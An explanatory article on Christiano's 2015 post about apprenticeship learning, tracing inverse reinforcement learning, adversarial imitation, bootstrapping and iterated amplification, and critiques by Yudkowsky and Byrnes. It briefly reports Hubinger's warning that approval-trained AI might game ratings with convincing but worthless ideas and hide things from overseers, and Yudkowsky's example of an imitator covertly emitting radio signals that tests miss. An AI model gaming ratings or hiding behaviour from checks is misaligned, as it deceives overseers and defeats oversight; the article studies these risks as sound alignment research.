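# Paul Christiano's "Elaborations of apprenticeship learning" and AI trained to imitate people

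## The 2015 post and the imitation method it starts from

Apprenticeship learning, also called imitation learning, trains an AI system by example. A human expert performs a task, and the system learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that behaves as the expert did. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down what doing the task well means, and for many tasks nobody can.

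In 2015 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student, wrote a short blog post about what this kind of training could contribute to AI control, his term for the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users intend. That problem is now usually called alignment, and "AI control" has come to mean containing models that one does not trust. Christiano wanted to know whether a system that learns by copying a person could stay safe and still become better at the task than that person. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him, he completed a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team. He then moved to the Alignment Research Center, which works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests.

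The post is from a blog that Christiano kept on Medium. The blog's index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. A second copy is on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, under the title *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*. The Medium address has "of" instead of "on".

Christiano says in the post that he had discussed all of its elaborations before. One of them, "meeting halfway", has its own post, dated 19 September 2015 in the bibliography of Taylor (2016), a research agenda that Christiano helped to inspire, so "Elaborations" dates from the last months of that year. He also refers in it to approval-directed agents, an older proposal of his. An approval-directed agent takes whichever action its human overseer would rate most highly on reflection, and pursues no further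 goal of its own. By late November 2015, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he was looking back on about a year of thinking about that idea. Iterated amplification, the better-known scheme in which a person and AI helpers together supply the training signal for a stronger system, came later, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018).

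### Why imitation, and which kind

Christiano's case for studying imitation rests on how he expected it to fail. With most approaches to AI control, the worry is that a system that behaves well while it is weak will stop behaving as intended once it is strong. He expected a system trained by apprenticeship learning to keep behaving acceptably but to perform less well than its abilities allowed. Both are failures of what he calls scalability, the requirement in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* that AI systems robustly become more helpful as they become more capable.

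Falling behind can do harm if developers then drop the safe method for a stronger one. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) points out that much of machine learning was already effectively imitation, since translation systems copied human translators and object recognition systems copied human labelers. His concern about scaling such techniques was that they "may simply stop working and so be replaced or augmented". The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also notes that even a perfect imitator only performs as well as its source, and that when imitators had beaten people, they typically did so by carrying out human sequences of actions faster and with fewer slips. It concludes that imitation was unlikely to stay competitive in the longer term, though imitators might serve as research assistants for other alignment work.

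Christiano saw the same fact partly as an advantage. If the safety problem and the performance problem with imitation are the same, ordinary AI researchers already have a reason to work on it. He also thought the work would still be useful if imitation turned out to be a dead end, since approval-directed agents run into many of the same issues, as may any design that avoids broad goal-directed reasoning.

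He then distinguishes two kinds of imitation. A *liberal* imitator tries to infer what the expert wants and pursues that, perhaps by quite different means. It needs a prior over the expert's possible preferences, a model of the expert's limits and constraints (otherwise it will treat every mistake as intended), and a way to combine the candidate preferences that remain. A *conservative* imitator has to do at least as well as the expert according to every preference function in some large class, so it doesn't need to find out which one the expert holds. For example, suppose a driver always slows down on one stretch of road. A liberal imitator may decide that the driver was only being timid, and speed up. A conservative imitator can't do this if the class includes a preference for going slowly on that stretch.

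Christiano chose the conservative version, though he said the particular choice was not important. He would not rely on an inference about the expert's values to judge policies very unlike the expert's own. He also sketched two intermediate versions, but in any version that avoids relying on such inferences, a person has to be able to do a task in substantially the same way before an AI system can do it.

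### The 2004 algorithm

Christiano turned to Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) for a concrete method. Their motivating example was highway driving. Both could drive competently, but neither believed he could write down a reward function (a numerical score for each situation) that captured what it means to drive well. Such a function has to weigh following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else against each other, and in practice engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the behavior looked right.

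They use a simulated world in which the states, actions and probabilities of moving from one state to the next are known, but the reward is not. They supply a list of k features, each a number between 0 and 1 describing the current state, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something. They assume the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of these features, R\*(s) = w\*·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values and w\* is the list of weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

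The quantity that does the work is a policy's *feature expectations*:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

This is the expected total of each feature under policy π, with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later moments count for less. Because the reward is linear, the value of a policy to the expert is w\*·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore worth the same to the expert, whatever the weights are, so the learner can match the expert's k feature expectations without discovering the weights.

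It does so in a loop:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any policy to begin with and compute its feature expectations as well.
2. Find the weights w, a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it places a boundary as far as possible from two groups of points. Here the expert is one group and the learner's attempts are the other.
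3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise treat w as the reward, and use reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a high score) to find the policy that does best under it. Add that policy to the collection and go back to step 2.

The loop leaves behind a collection of policies. A designer can look through them and pick one. Alternatively the system can mix them, by rolling a weighted die at the start of each attempt and following whichever policy comes up until the attempt is over. Mixing policies averages their feature expectations, so the learner can reach any weighted average of the points it has found, and it takes the one nearest to μ_E. The margin t in step 2 turns out to equal the distance to that nearest point. When the loop stops, then, the mixture π̃ lies within ε of the expert, and for every weight vector w of length at most 1

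|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the limits on the two lengths. The expert's real weights, which nobody ever wrote down, are among the allowed ones, so the mixture is worth about as much as the expert's own driving when judged by those weights.

This is a simple case of conservative imitation. The "large class" of preferences is the set of all linear rewards of bounded size, and the guarantee covers all of them at once. For every w in the class, −w is also in the class, so a learner that does better than the expert on one reward does worse on its opposite. The learner can avoid doing worse on any reward only by matching the expert exactly, which is why the conservative rule forces close copying. In a companion post, Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano observes that the method will never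 outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that a linear measure can detect. Strictly, that holds for the mixture. A designer who picks a single policy by hand may get one that is better than the expert's in the designer's own judgment, and Abbeel and Ng describe their result as performance comparable to or better than the expert's.

A small example with two features illustrates the loop. The first feature is the share of time in the right lane, and the second is the share of time in collision. The expert has (0.6, 0) and the learner's first policy has (0.2, 0.3). The difference is (0.4, −0.3), which has length 0.5, so the margin is 0.5 and the weights are (0.8, −0.6), which reward keeping right and penalize crashing. Reinforcement learning on that reward might produce a policy with (0.9, 0), which never crashes but stays in the right lane more than the expert does. The best mixture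 now uses the first policy about 36% of the time and the second about 64%, which gives roughly (0.65, 0.11), and the margin falls to about 0.12.

On the next pass, the weights are about (−0.39, −0.92). The weight on the right lane is now negative because the mixture spends slightly too long there, even though the expert clearly likes that lane. The weights describe whatever currently separates the expert from the learner, so they are a poor guide to what the expert wants. Christiano therefore prefers to call w a classifier, a model that predicts whether a performance came from the human or the AI. Abbeel and Ng call it a reward function but stress that their procedure need not recover the true one. Christiano interprets the algorithm as a game between a learner, whom he names Arthur, and a classifier, Eva, with Hugh as the human demonstrator.

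Suppose the third policy avoids both collisions and the right lane, which puts it at (0, 0). A mixture of two parts of the second policy to one part of the third then averages exactly (0.6, 0), and the loop stops. But the car keeps to the right lane on two drives in three and never enters it on the others, so no single drive looks like the expert's. A linear classifier that works on averages cannot detect this difference.

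### What the method did on the road

Abbeel and Ng built a simulator in which the car traveled at a fixed 25 meters per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or off either side of the road. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, using 15 features, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection. Some of the styles were deliberately bad, such as "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible, and "middle lane", which meant staying in the middle lane and driving through anything in the way.

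| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.009 |

The learned drivers recognizably reproduced each style, including the bad ones. The nasty one crashed slightly more than its demonstrator. The weights mostly make sense too. For example, the weight on collisions is close to zero for the middle-lane driver, who was indifferent to other cars. Other features matched less closely. The nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, and the learned policy spent 32%. There was no true reward to score the policies against, so the evidence is these feature counts and the researchers' own impression of the driving.

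Two minutes is far less data than the amount Abbeel and Ng prove is enough. They show that on the order of 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. For 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth on features scaled from 0 to 1, and 95% confidence, that is about 19,000 demonstrations. They used one per style, but the formula is very cautious, and fewer demonstrations can be enough.

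A second experiment compared the algorithm with simpler ways of copying the expert, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with rewards hidden in a few regions. One of these repeated the expert's action in each cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random in the others. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations, because it had learned a compact description of where the expert was heading and could apply it in unfamiliar cells. The method still depends on someone having listed the right features, and if the true reward is not quite linear in those features, performance falls in proportion to the mismatch.

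### Neural networks in place of the linear classifier

In the Arbital text, Christiano wished that someone would try the same technique with neural networks instead of the support vector machine, and he suggested Go as a test. He said he knew of no such work but wouldn't be surprised if it existed.

A method very close to the one he described appeared the next year. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) cast apprenticeship learning as a contest between a learner and an opponent. The learner picks a policy, and the opponent picks the cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) under which the learner does worst compared with the expert. The learner then changes its policy to do better under that cost function. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is the case in which the opponent may only use linear cost functions. Ho and Ermon object that if no linear cost function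 explains the expert's behavior, doing as well as the expert under all of them does not amount to imitating the expert.

Ho and Ermon also examined the opposite extreme, an opponent free to use any cost function. The learner must then copy exactly how often the expert takes each action in each state. With a finite set of demonstrations, this is useless in a large environment, because the expert will never have visited most states and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Their algorithm lies between the two extremes. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Ho and Ermon train a network to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's, while training the learner's policy to make them hard to tell apart. On simulated physical control tasks, the method beat its competitors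 by a wide margin. It also avoids a weakness of plain supervised copying, in which a small error takes the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it makes further errors.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, later used the same kind of contest to teach a language model to reason. Developers usually train reasoning by reinforcement learning on problems where a program, the verifier, can check the answer. Many tasks have no such program but have plenty of good human answers. Plain training on those answers doesn't show the model how to reason its way to them, and computing how likely the model is to reach a given answer would require summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to it.

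Their method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reads a question, reasons, and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer next to an expert's, reasons about the pair, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a point for picking correctly, the policy earns one for fooling it, and each gets a partial reward for a tie. The critic sees answers in pairs because, if it saw them one at a time, it would be reduced to guessing as the policy improved, which would make the training signal noisy. The tie option gives it an alternative to guessing. The researchers tried tie rewards for the critic between 0.52 and 0.60, slightly more than the 0.5 that guessing would earn on average, so a critic that can't tell the answers apart does better by declaring a tie. The critic also keeps training on old answers so that it can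 still detect tricks it has caught before.

On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RARO reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for plain imitation of the expert answers and 57.7% for training with a verifier. Allowing longer reasoning raised the RARO model's score to 61.3% but left plain imitation's unchanged. On DeepMath, a collection of harder mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter RARO model scored 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best other method without a verifier and 66.2% for training with one. Plain imitation scored 42.3%, slightly below the untrained starting model's 44.2%. In poetry, where no verifier exists, the 7-billion-parameter RARO model's poem beat the expert's 25.0% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5 as judge, compared with 5.9% for plain imitation.

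Those are good results for the idea Christiano wanted someone to try, but Cai and colleagues tested it only on small models, and it proved fragile. On DeepMath with the smallest model, RARO's score fell from 41.3% to 35.4% without the store of old answers and to 35.9% without reasoning by the critic, both about the same as plain imitation (35.7%).

RARO also imitates the expert less closely than Christiano had in mind. The critic compares only finished answers, not the reasoning behind them, so the model may reach an answer in a way no expert would. On Countdown it learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack, none of which was in the demonstrations. The old limit still applies to the answers, because once the critic cannot distinguish the model's answers from the expert's, it cannot reward further improvement.

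## Bootstrapping: imitating a person who has AI assistants

Since even a perfect imitator is only as good as the person it copies, Christiano's first elaboration keeps the imitation and changes the demonstrator. The AI imitates a person who has AI assistants, and the assistants come from the same kind of training. The process is a loop:

1. The expert does the task with help from the current assistants.
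2. The AI learns to imitate what the expert and the assistants do together.
3. The newly trained AI becomes the assistant, and the expert starts again.

On the first pass the assistants are useless, so the AI learns to do what the expert does alone. On the next pass the expert can hand parts of the job to copies of the AI that are about as good as the expert, and should do a little better than before. The AI then learns to match that performance. Christiano thought that in principle this could take the AI well past human level. He added in the Arbital text that the passes need not be separate, since it may be most efficient to always give the expert the current version of the AI and keep training it as they work.

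He calls this bootstrapping, and expected it to usually mean widening the task. A chess player gets little from an assistant that only proposes moves, but might want assistants that evaluate a move or pick out the key considerations in a position. The expert therefore has to demonstrate these tasks as well as choosing moves, and the AI learns to do all of them.

### When the human adds nothing

Christiano worried that in some domains the loop would turn into an ordinary algorithm with a person needlessly inside it. The algorithm he had in mind is Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action it moves that estimate closer to

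r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, according to the current estimates. Repeated many times, this carries information about how games end back to the moves that led there.

Suppose the chess expert evaluates a move by playing it on the board, asking the assistant to evaluate each continuation, and reporting the best value (with an adjustment for the opponent's turns). The AI learns to imitate these reports and becomes the next assistant. This is essentially Q-learning, except that a person does the arithmetic, so each training example takes far longer to produce.

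Christiano found this partly reassuring, presumably because Q-learning is at least known to work. But he concluded that a convincing demonstration of bootstrapping would need a human who adds enough to the mechanical procedure to justify involving them. If the mechanical procedure is already the best one, developers would need a way to reduce the human's involvement to an acceptable level. He thought a good demonstration was probably possible only in a carefully chosen domain, where AI was much better than people and training data was affordable.

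### How errors add up

Each round of bootstrapping builds on answers from the round before, so mistakes can accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that the expert asks the assistant five questions per task. Before any bootstrapping, the AI copies the expert working alone, so its answer amounts to one human step. After one round, the answer depends on 1 + 5 = 6 steps, after two rounds on 31, and after three on 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156. If each step fails independently 1% of the time and nobody checks the work, the chance that all 156 steps succeed is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%.

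Checking and redundancy change the result a great deal, as long as the failures really are independent:

| What happens at each step | Chance that all 156 steps come out right |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 21% |
| A checker catches nine failures in ten, and someone redoes the step | 85% |
| Three independent attempts, and the majority wins | 95% |
| Three attempts, but half of the failures affect all three | 45% |

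The last row is probably the most realistic of the four. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, 475 people judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over about five judgments per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Five people, each with an independent 75% chance of being right, would reach about 90% by majority vote, so people evidently often misjudged the same sentences. Copies of a single AI model may well share even more of their mistakes.

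The illustration is also too pessimistic in assuming that any failed step ruins the answer. In practice, many questions to an assistant only turn up one more consideration, and the expert can reach a good answer without it.

### Iterated amplification

Bootstrapping became the core of iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018. They write H for the human expert, X for the AI, and Amplify(X) for the expert working with several copies of X. In their version, H splits a question into subquestions, X answers each of them, and H combines the answers. They then train X to give the same final answer without splitting the question.

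Asking a person to do this for every training example would cost too much, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate the person's part. Four processes run at once: H works through some questions with X while the system records every decision, H′ learns from those records, H′ and X together answer a much larger number of questions, and X learns from those answers. H′ needs much less data than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

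The researchers chose five toy problems. In one, X is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must find where one item ends up after dozens of shuffles. To find where it ends up after 2k shuffles, H asks where it is after k shuffles, then asks where k more shuffles would move it from there. The other problems were following a chain of variable assignments, adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding the root of a tree.

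In these experiments, a hand-written program played the expert, with no human involved. The system called on it between 6,000 times (for variable assignments) and 24,000 times (for network distances). A comparison model, trained by ordinary supervised learning on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. The system learned the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown relative to that model, and used about twice as much computation per question. It also trained on a very large number of examples, but it generated them itself, which reduced how much an outside expert had to supply.

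Roughly as expected, X was always a little less accurate than the combination it was imitating, and that combination was slightly less accurate at each level of problem depth than X was at the level below. These losses of accuracy stayed manageable on the tasks tested. The system moved on to larger problems only after X could predict at least 85% of its training answers, and some of the decompositions included checks. On the network problem, for example, the program tested whether a proposed first step was next to the starting point before relying on it.

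H′ is a good way to meet Christiano's demand for less human involvement, at least when the person's part is easy to learn. His other condition, that the human add enough to justify their involvement, remained untested. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people can break real problems into useful pieces. They also note that their method is close to Expert Iteration and AlphaZero, in which a search procedure acts as the expert and the result of the game determines what counts as good play. In iterated amplification, a good answer is defined only by how the expert splits questions and combines the results. The method therefore needs a human expert, and experiments that use a program instead leave open the most important question, which is whether people can do this well.

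### Copying the helped person or seeking approval

The AI can learn from a person who has AI assistants in two ways, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls *imitative amplification* and *approval-based amplification*. In imitative amplification, the AI learns to give the answer that the person would give with the assistants' help. In approval-based amplification, the AI gives its own answer, the person rates it with the assistants' help, and the AI learns to get high ratings.

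Christiano described the approval version before the imitation version. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, from December 2014, the overseer, Hugh, rates Arthur's actions and may consult Arthur when deciding on a rating. As Arthur learns, Hugh gets better advice and becomes a better judge. Hugh only needs to rate a sample of the actions, because a model can learn from these to predict his ratings of the rest. Later work on amplification moved back toward the approval version, and the 2018 paper already suggested that many important applications would use a learned reward instead of copying.

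One reason is that judging an answer is often easier than producing it. An AI that seeks approval can offer an idea that no person would have had, as long as a person can recognize it as good. Christiano also came to think that copying breaks down once the person being helped can do things that the AI can't. The closest copy the AI can produce may then be a bad one. For example, a weak chess program might copy a grandmaster's queen sacrifice but not the ten moves that justify it, and so lose its queen for nothing. A program trained on ratings can choose a simpler move that it can follow up. The approval version was also easier to test on people, because they needed fewer steps to complete a task.

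Training for approval introduces a new risk. With perfect imitation, the loop ends in a tree made up entirely of people, each of whom can consult others, who can consult others in turn. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". With training for approval, the tree also contains AI systems at every level, each trained to win the approval of a person who consults an earlier AI system. Hubinger warns that some of these systems might game the ratings with ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be worthless. If the flaws took a long time to surface, the method might at first look better than it is. Training for approval could also make a model more inclined to hide things from its overseer. He leaves open whether the approval version would end up more or less capable than HCH.

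### Whether people with assistants outperform the AI

Both versions assume that a person coordinating copies of the AI does better than the AI alone. Christiano and colleagues stress that the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the AI still has something to learn from. But if the person adds nothing, or makes the results worse, the AI stops improving.

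Research on human-AI teams is discouraging on this point. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pooled 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 measurements from experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Their 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), it found that teams gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was.

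This is a bad pattern for bootstrapping, because the rounds meant to take the AI past human level are the ones in which it is already stronger than the person. The AI can also overtake the person quickly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 newer models outscored doctors without human input. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as they do in bootstrapping. That finding is exploratory, and other features of the experiments may explain it.

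The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues shows that people and an AI together can be more accurate than the AI alone, even when the AI is better than people overall. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, well above the people's majority vote. They sent people only the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the AI was least confident. On those, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

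The researchers then gave people AI help on the hard sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI also gave its reasoning and verdict, people accepted its mistakes too, and their overall accuracy did not improve. The combined system reached 91.3% when it used majority votes from people who saw only the evidence. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the researchers had collected the unassisted votes earlier, from less experienced people. In a later round, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. By then the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

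Jain and colleagues did not train a new AI on the combined judgments, so they tested only the first half of the loop. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robotics experiment that completed the whole loop once. People remotely steered a robot through a task that involved grasping and inserting a part, either directly or with help from an AI copilot. The researchers then trained one robot policy to imitate the assisted demonstrations and another to imitate the direct ones.

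| Training data | Grasps (of 20) | Insertions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of attempts, assisted | 18 | 11 |
| Same number of attempts, direct | 7 | 1 |
| Same number of successes, assisted | 19 | 9 |
| Same number of successes, direct | 6 | 0 |

The most important comparison is the one with equal numbers of successful demonstrations. It indicates that the copilot not only produced more successes but also made the demonstrations more consistent and therefore easier to learn from. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) describes other robot systems that start with a weak assistant, use it to collect better demonstrations, retrain it to take over more of the work, and then repeat the process.

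These results support Christiano's basic idea that imitating a person who has help can produce a better AI than imitating the person alone. But they involve hand-eye coordination, where an operator struggling with remote controls has obvious room to improve. They give no evidence that the loop would keep improving the AI past the best human performance.

### Whether imperfect copies stay good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted that a perfect imitation of a good person would be just as good, and considered this the most interesting part of Christiano's approach. His doubt, set out in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), is about imperfect copies. He sees little to worry about if the copy is exactly like the person but slightly less intelligent, but if all we know is that people can't tell the copy from the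 original, we have no protection against flaws that people can't detect. He gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also manipulates the computer's memory to send out radio signals, which a test of whether it solves the cube would never reveal.

The same gap exists in the classifier version of apprenticeship learning, where the guarantee covers only differences that the classifier can learn to detect. Yudkowsky adds that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people exactly would therefore be more capable than they are, and its developers would need some other way to make it safe.

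He also doubts that combining well-intentioned people makes the whole system well-intentioned. If each person in the tree works for one day, answers one narrow question, and never sees the overall plan, their good intentions can't guide that plan, because none of them understands it. He asked how people who could learn only basic algebra in a day could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some larger program.

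In replies printed alongside the objections, Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and says he isn't relying on it. He wants a stronger overseer, made up of a person and AI assistants, to inspect the weaker AI's reasoning as well as its output. He also wants training methods that rule out catastrophic behavior even in unusual situations. With both, the copies could make many mistakes without becoming harmful. For the whole tree, he argues that harmful behavior comes from particular kinds of optimization, and that the aim is to combine the parts without introducing any of them. He admits that if either the inspection or the reliable training proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that the approach was doomed.

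These replies make safety depend much less on the imitation and more on the oversight. The two men agree that ordinary, imperfect copying is not enough by itself, but disagree about how hard the missing parts are to build. They also agree that efficiency matters. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal to the approach. The twofold overhead in the 2018 experiments is therefore encouraging, although real tasks would be much harder.

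### Whether an imitator can keep learning

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a different objection, that imitation can't teach a system to keep learning. His example is a neural network that learns an Atari game by Q-learning, starting from nothing and improving over a million steps. A second network is trained to predict the first one's moves throughout that period, and then its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are frozen. It may play as well as the first network did at any stage it observed, but Byrnes thinks that, unlike the first network, it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves. The first network improves by changing its weights, and the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes with fixed weights.

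Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. He argues that an imitator might copy someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a known subject, but could not copy the years of learning in which a person builds a new field. He thinks longer memory or written notes don't solve the problem, because a reader who doesn't understand a subject won't understand notes about it. Critics replied that a model can write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and that further training might make it good at this. Byrnes limits his claim to imitation and takes no position on how much today's leading models, which are also trained with reinforcement learning, depend on it.

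The argument is strong against a single frozen imitator, but in Christiano's loop the retraining happens outside the imitator. In each round the AI only has to match what the AI-assisted person can do at that point, and then ordinary training changes its weights, so it never has to imitate the process of learning. In the 2018 experiments, which are a small example, X began by answering at random and ended up answering in one go questions that no single step of the decomposition could have solved. Byrnes himself says that if a system of this kind worked, the learning would come from the program that gathers data and retrains the model, not from imitation.

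He doesn't expect it to work. He has long doubted iterated amplification, and he thinks language models that train on their own output without outside input won't arrive at useful new concepts. In Christiano's loop, an expert who spends months on a problem with AI help may come up with a new concept and demonstrate how to use it, and the next AI can learn it. But that takes a lot of expensive human time. The usual ways to reduce that time are to limit people to short tasks or replace them with a model like H′. Any new concept then has to come from combining many short steps, each of which someone could already do. The 2018 experiments couldn't test whether that is possible, because the researchers had written the decompositions in advance.

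## Adjusting the demonstration and explaining each step

Bootstrapping makes the expert more capable and therefore harder to copy. Even a person working alone does things that an AI system can't reproduce, though the system may do the job equally well in another way. In Christiano's second elaboration, meeting halfway, the person does the task differently so that the AI can copy them. In his third, explanation, each step comes with a reason, because a single step is often hard to judge by itself.

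### When the closest copy is a failure

In a companion post, *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. His example is a robot learning to stack blocks from a human. The human succeeds in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the human's failure almost exactly.

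Which robot is the closest copy depends on the measure of closeness. The table compares three robots that stack slowly whenever they don't fail.

| Measure | Never fails | Fails 5% of the time | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the human in a given trial | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Divergence of robot from human | infinite | infinite | 3.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
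| Total variation distance | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Divergence of human from robot | infinite | infinite | infinite |

In the last four rows, a lower number means a closer copy. The divergence of robot from human (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) is

Σ r(x) · ln( r(x) / h(x) ),

where r(x) and h(x) are how often the robot and the human do x. The human never stacks slowly, so any chance of slow stacking puts a zero under the fraction and makes the sum infinite. Only a robot that always fails gets a finite score, ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

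Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in frequency. For a robot that fails with probability q, where q is at least 5%, it is ½(0.95 + (1 − q) + (q − 0.05)) = 0.95. The distance is the same for every such q, so a robot that always fails scores the same as one that fails 5% of the time.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) works out which divergence each imitation method minimizes. Plain supervised copying minimizes the divergence of human from robot. Generative adversarial imitation learning minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in the stacking example is lowest for the robot that always fails. The paper recommends minimizing the divergence of robot from human. In its example, an expert avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. A learner that minimizes the recommended divergence settles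 on one side, while a learner that minimizes one of the others may average the two and hit the tree. The recommendation is good when the learner can copy at least one of the expert's good options. In the stacking example, the robot can match the human only in failing, so minimizing the recommended divergence produces a robot that always fails.

The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen was not persuaded, and argued in the discussion under his post *Just Imitate Humans?* that good sequence prediction, meaning minimizing the divergence of human from robot, is a sufficient target. He expected such a predictor to learn everything a human does that it is able to learn. He thought that wanting the robot to simply get the blocks stacked was just wishing for safe general AI.

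Minimizing the divergence, as Cohen proposes, doesn't help this robot, since the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does. If the robot could manage a fast stack once in a thousand trials, the divergence would be finite, but it would be lowest if the robot always tried to stack fast and failed the other 999 times, because the human never stacks slowly. Cohen's proposal avoids physical limits like the robot's, since his imitators copy keystrokes, which a machine can reproduce exactly. But a model can also fall short because it is too small or has seen too little data, and in bootstrapping the behavior it has to imitate keeps getting harder.

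The user wants a slow, successful stack, which the human never demonstrates. Christiano's fallback was to have the AI maximize something, as in liberal imitation or training for approval. He considered this sensible but hoped to avoid some of the problems of maximization.

### Meeting halfway

The human can instead change the demonstration. If they take 10 seconds to stack the blocks, the robot can copy that, and every divergence in the table can fall to zero.

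*Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game between Hugh the human, Arthur the AI and Eva the classifier:

| Player | What the player sees | What the player tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh | The situation and how Eva tells the two apart | Complete the task and, within that limit, make Eva guess "Arthur" |
| Arthur | The situation, with no description of the task | Make Eva guess "Hugh" |
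| Eva | The situation and both attempts | Guess correctly |

In ordinary use, Arthur would act alone most of the time. Occasionally the system would pause before carrying out Arthur's action and call in Hugh, who can question Eva but can't see what Arthur proposed. Hugh produces his own action, and Eva guesses which of the two is Hugh's. If she is right, she gains 1 point and Arthur loses 1. If she is wrong, she loses 1 and Arthur gains 1. Arthur chooses every action as though it were about to be checked this way.

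The game ends when a player gets stuck. If Eva can't tell Arthur and Hugh apart, Arthur must be completing the task, because Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to recognize success. If she can tell them apart, either Hugh can't do the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh. Eva's and Arthur's scores depend only on the guesses, so neither has any reason to care what happens in the world, and only Hugh is looking for a way to complete the task.

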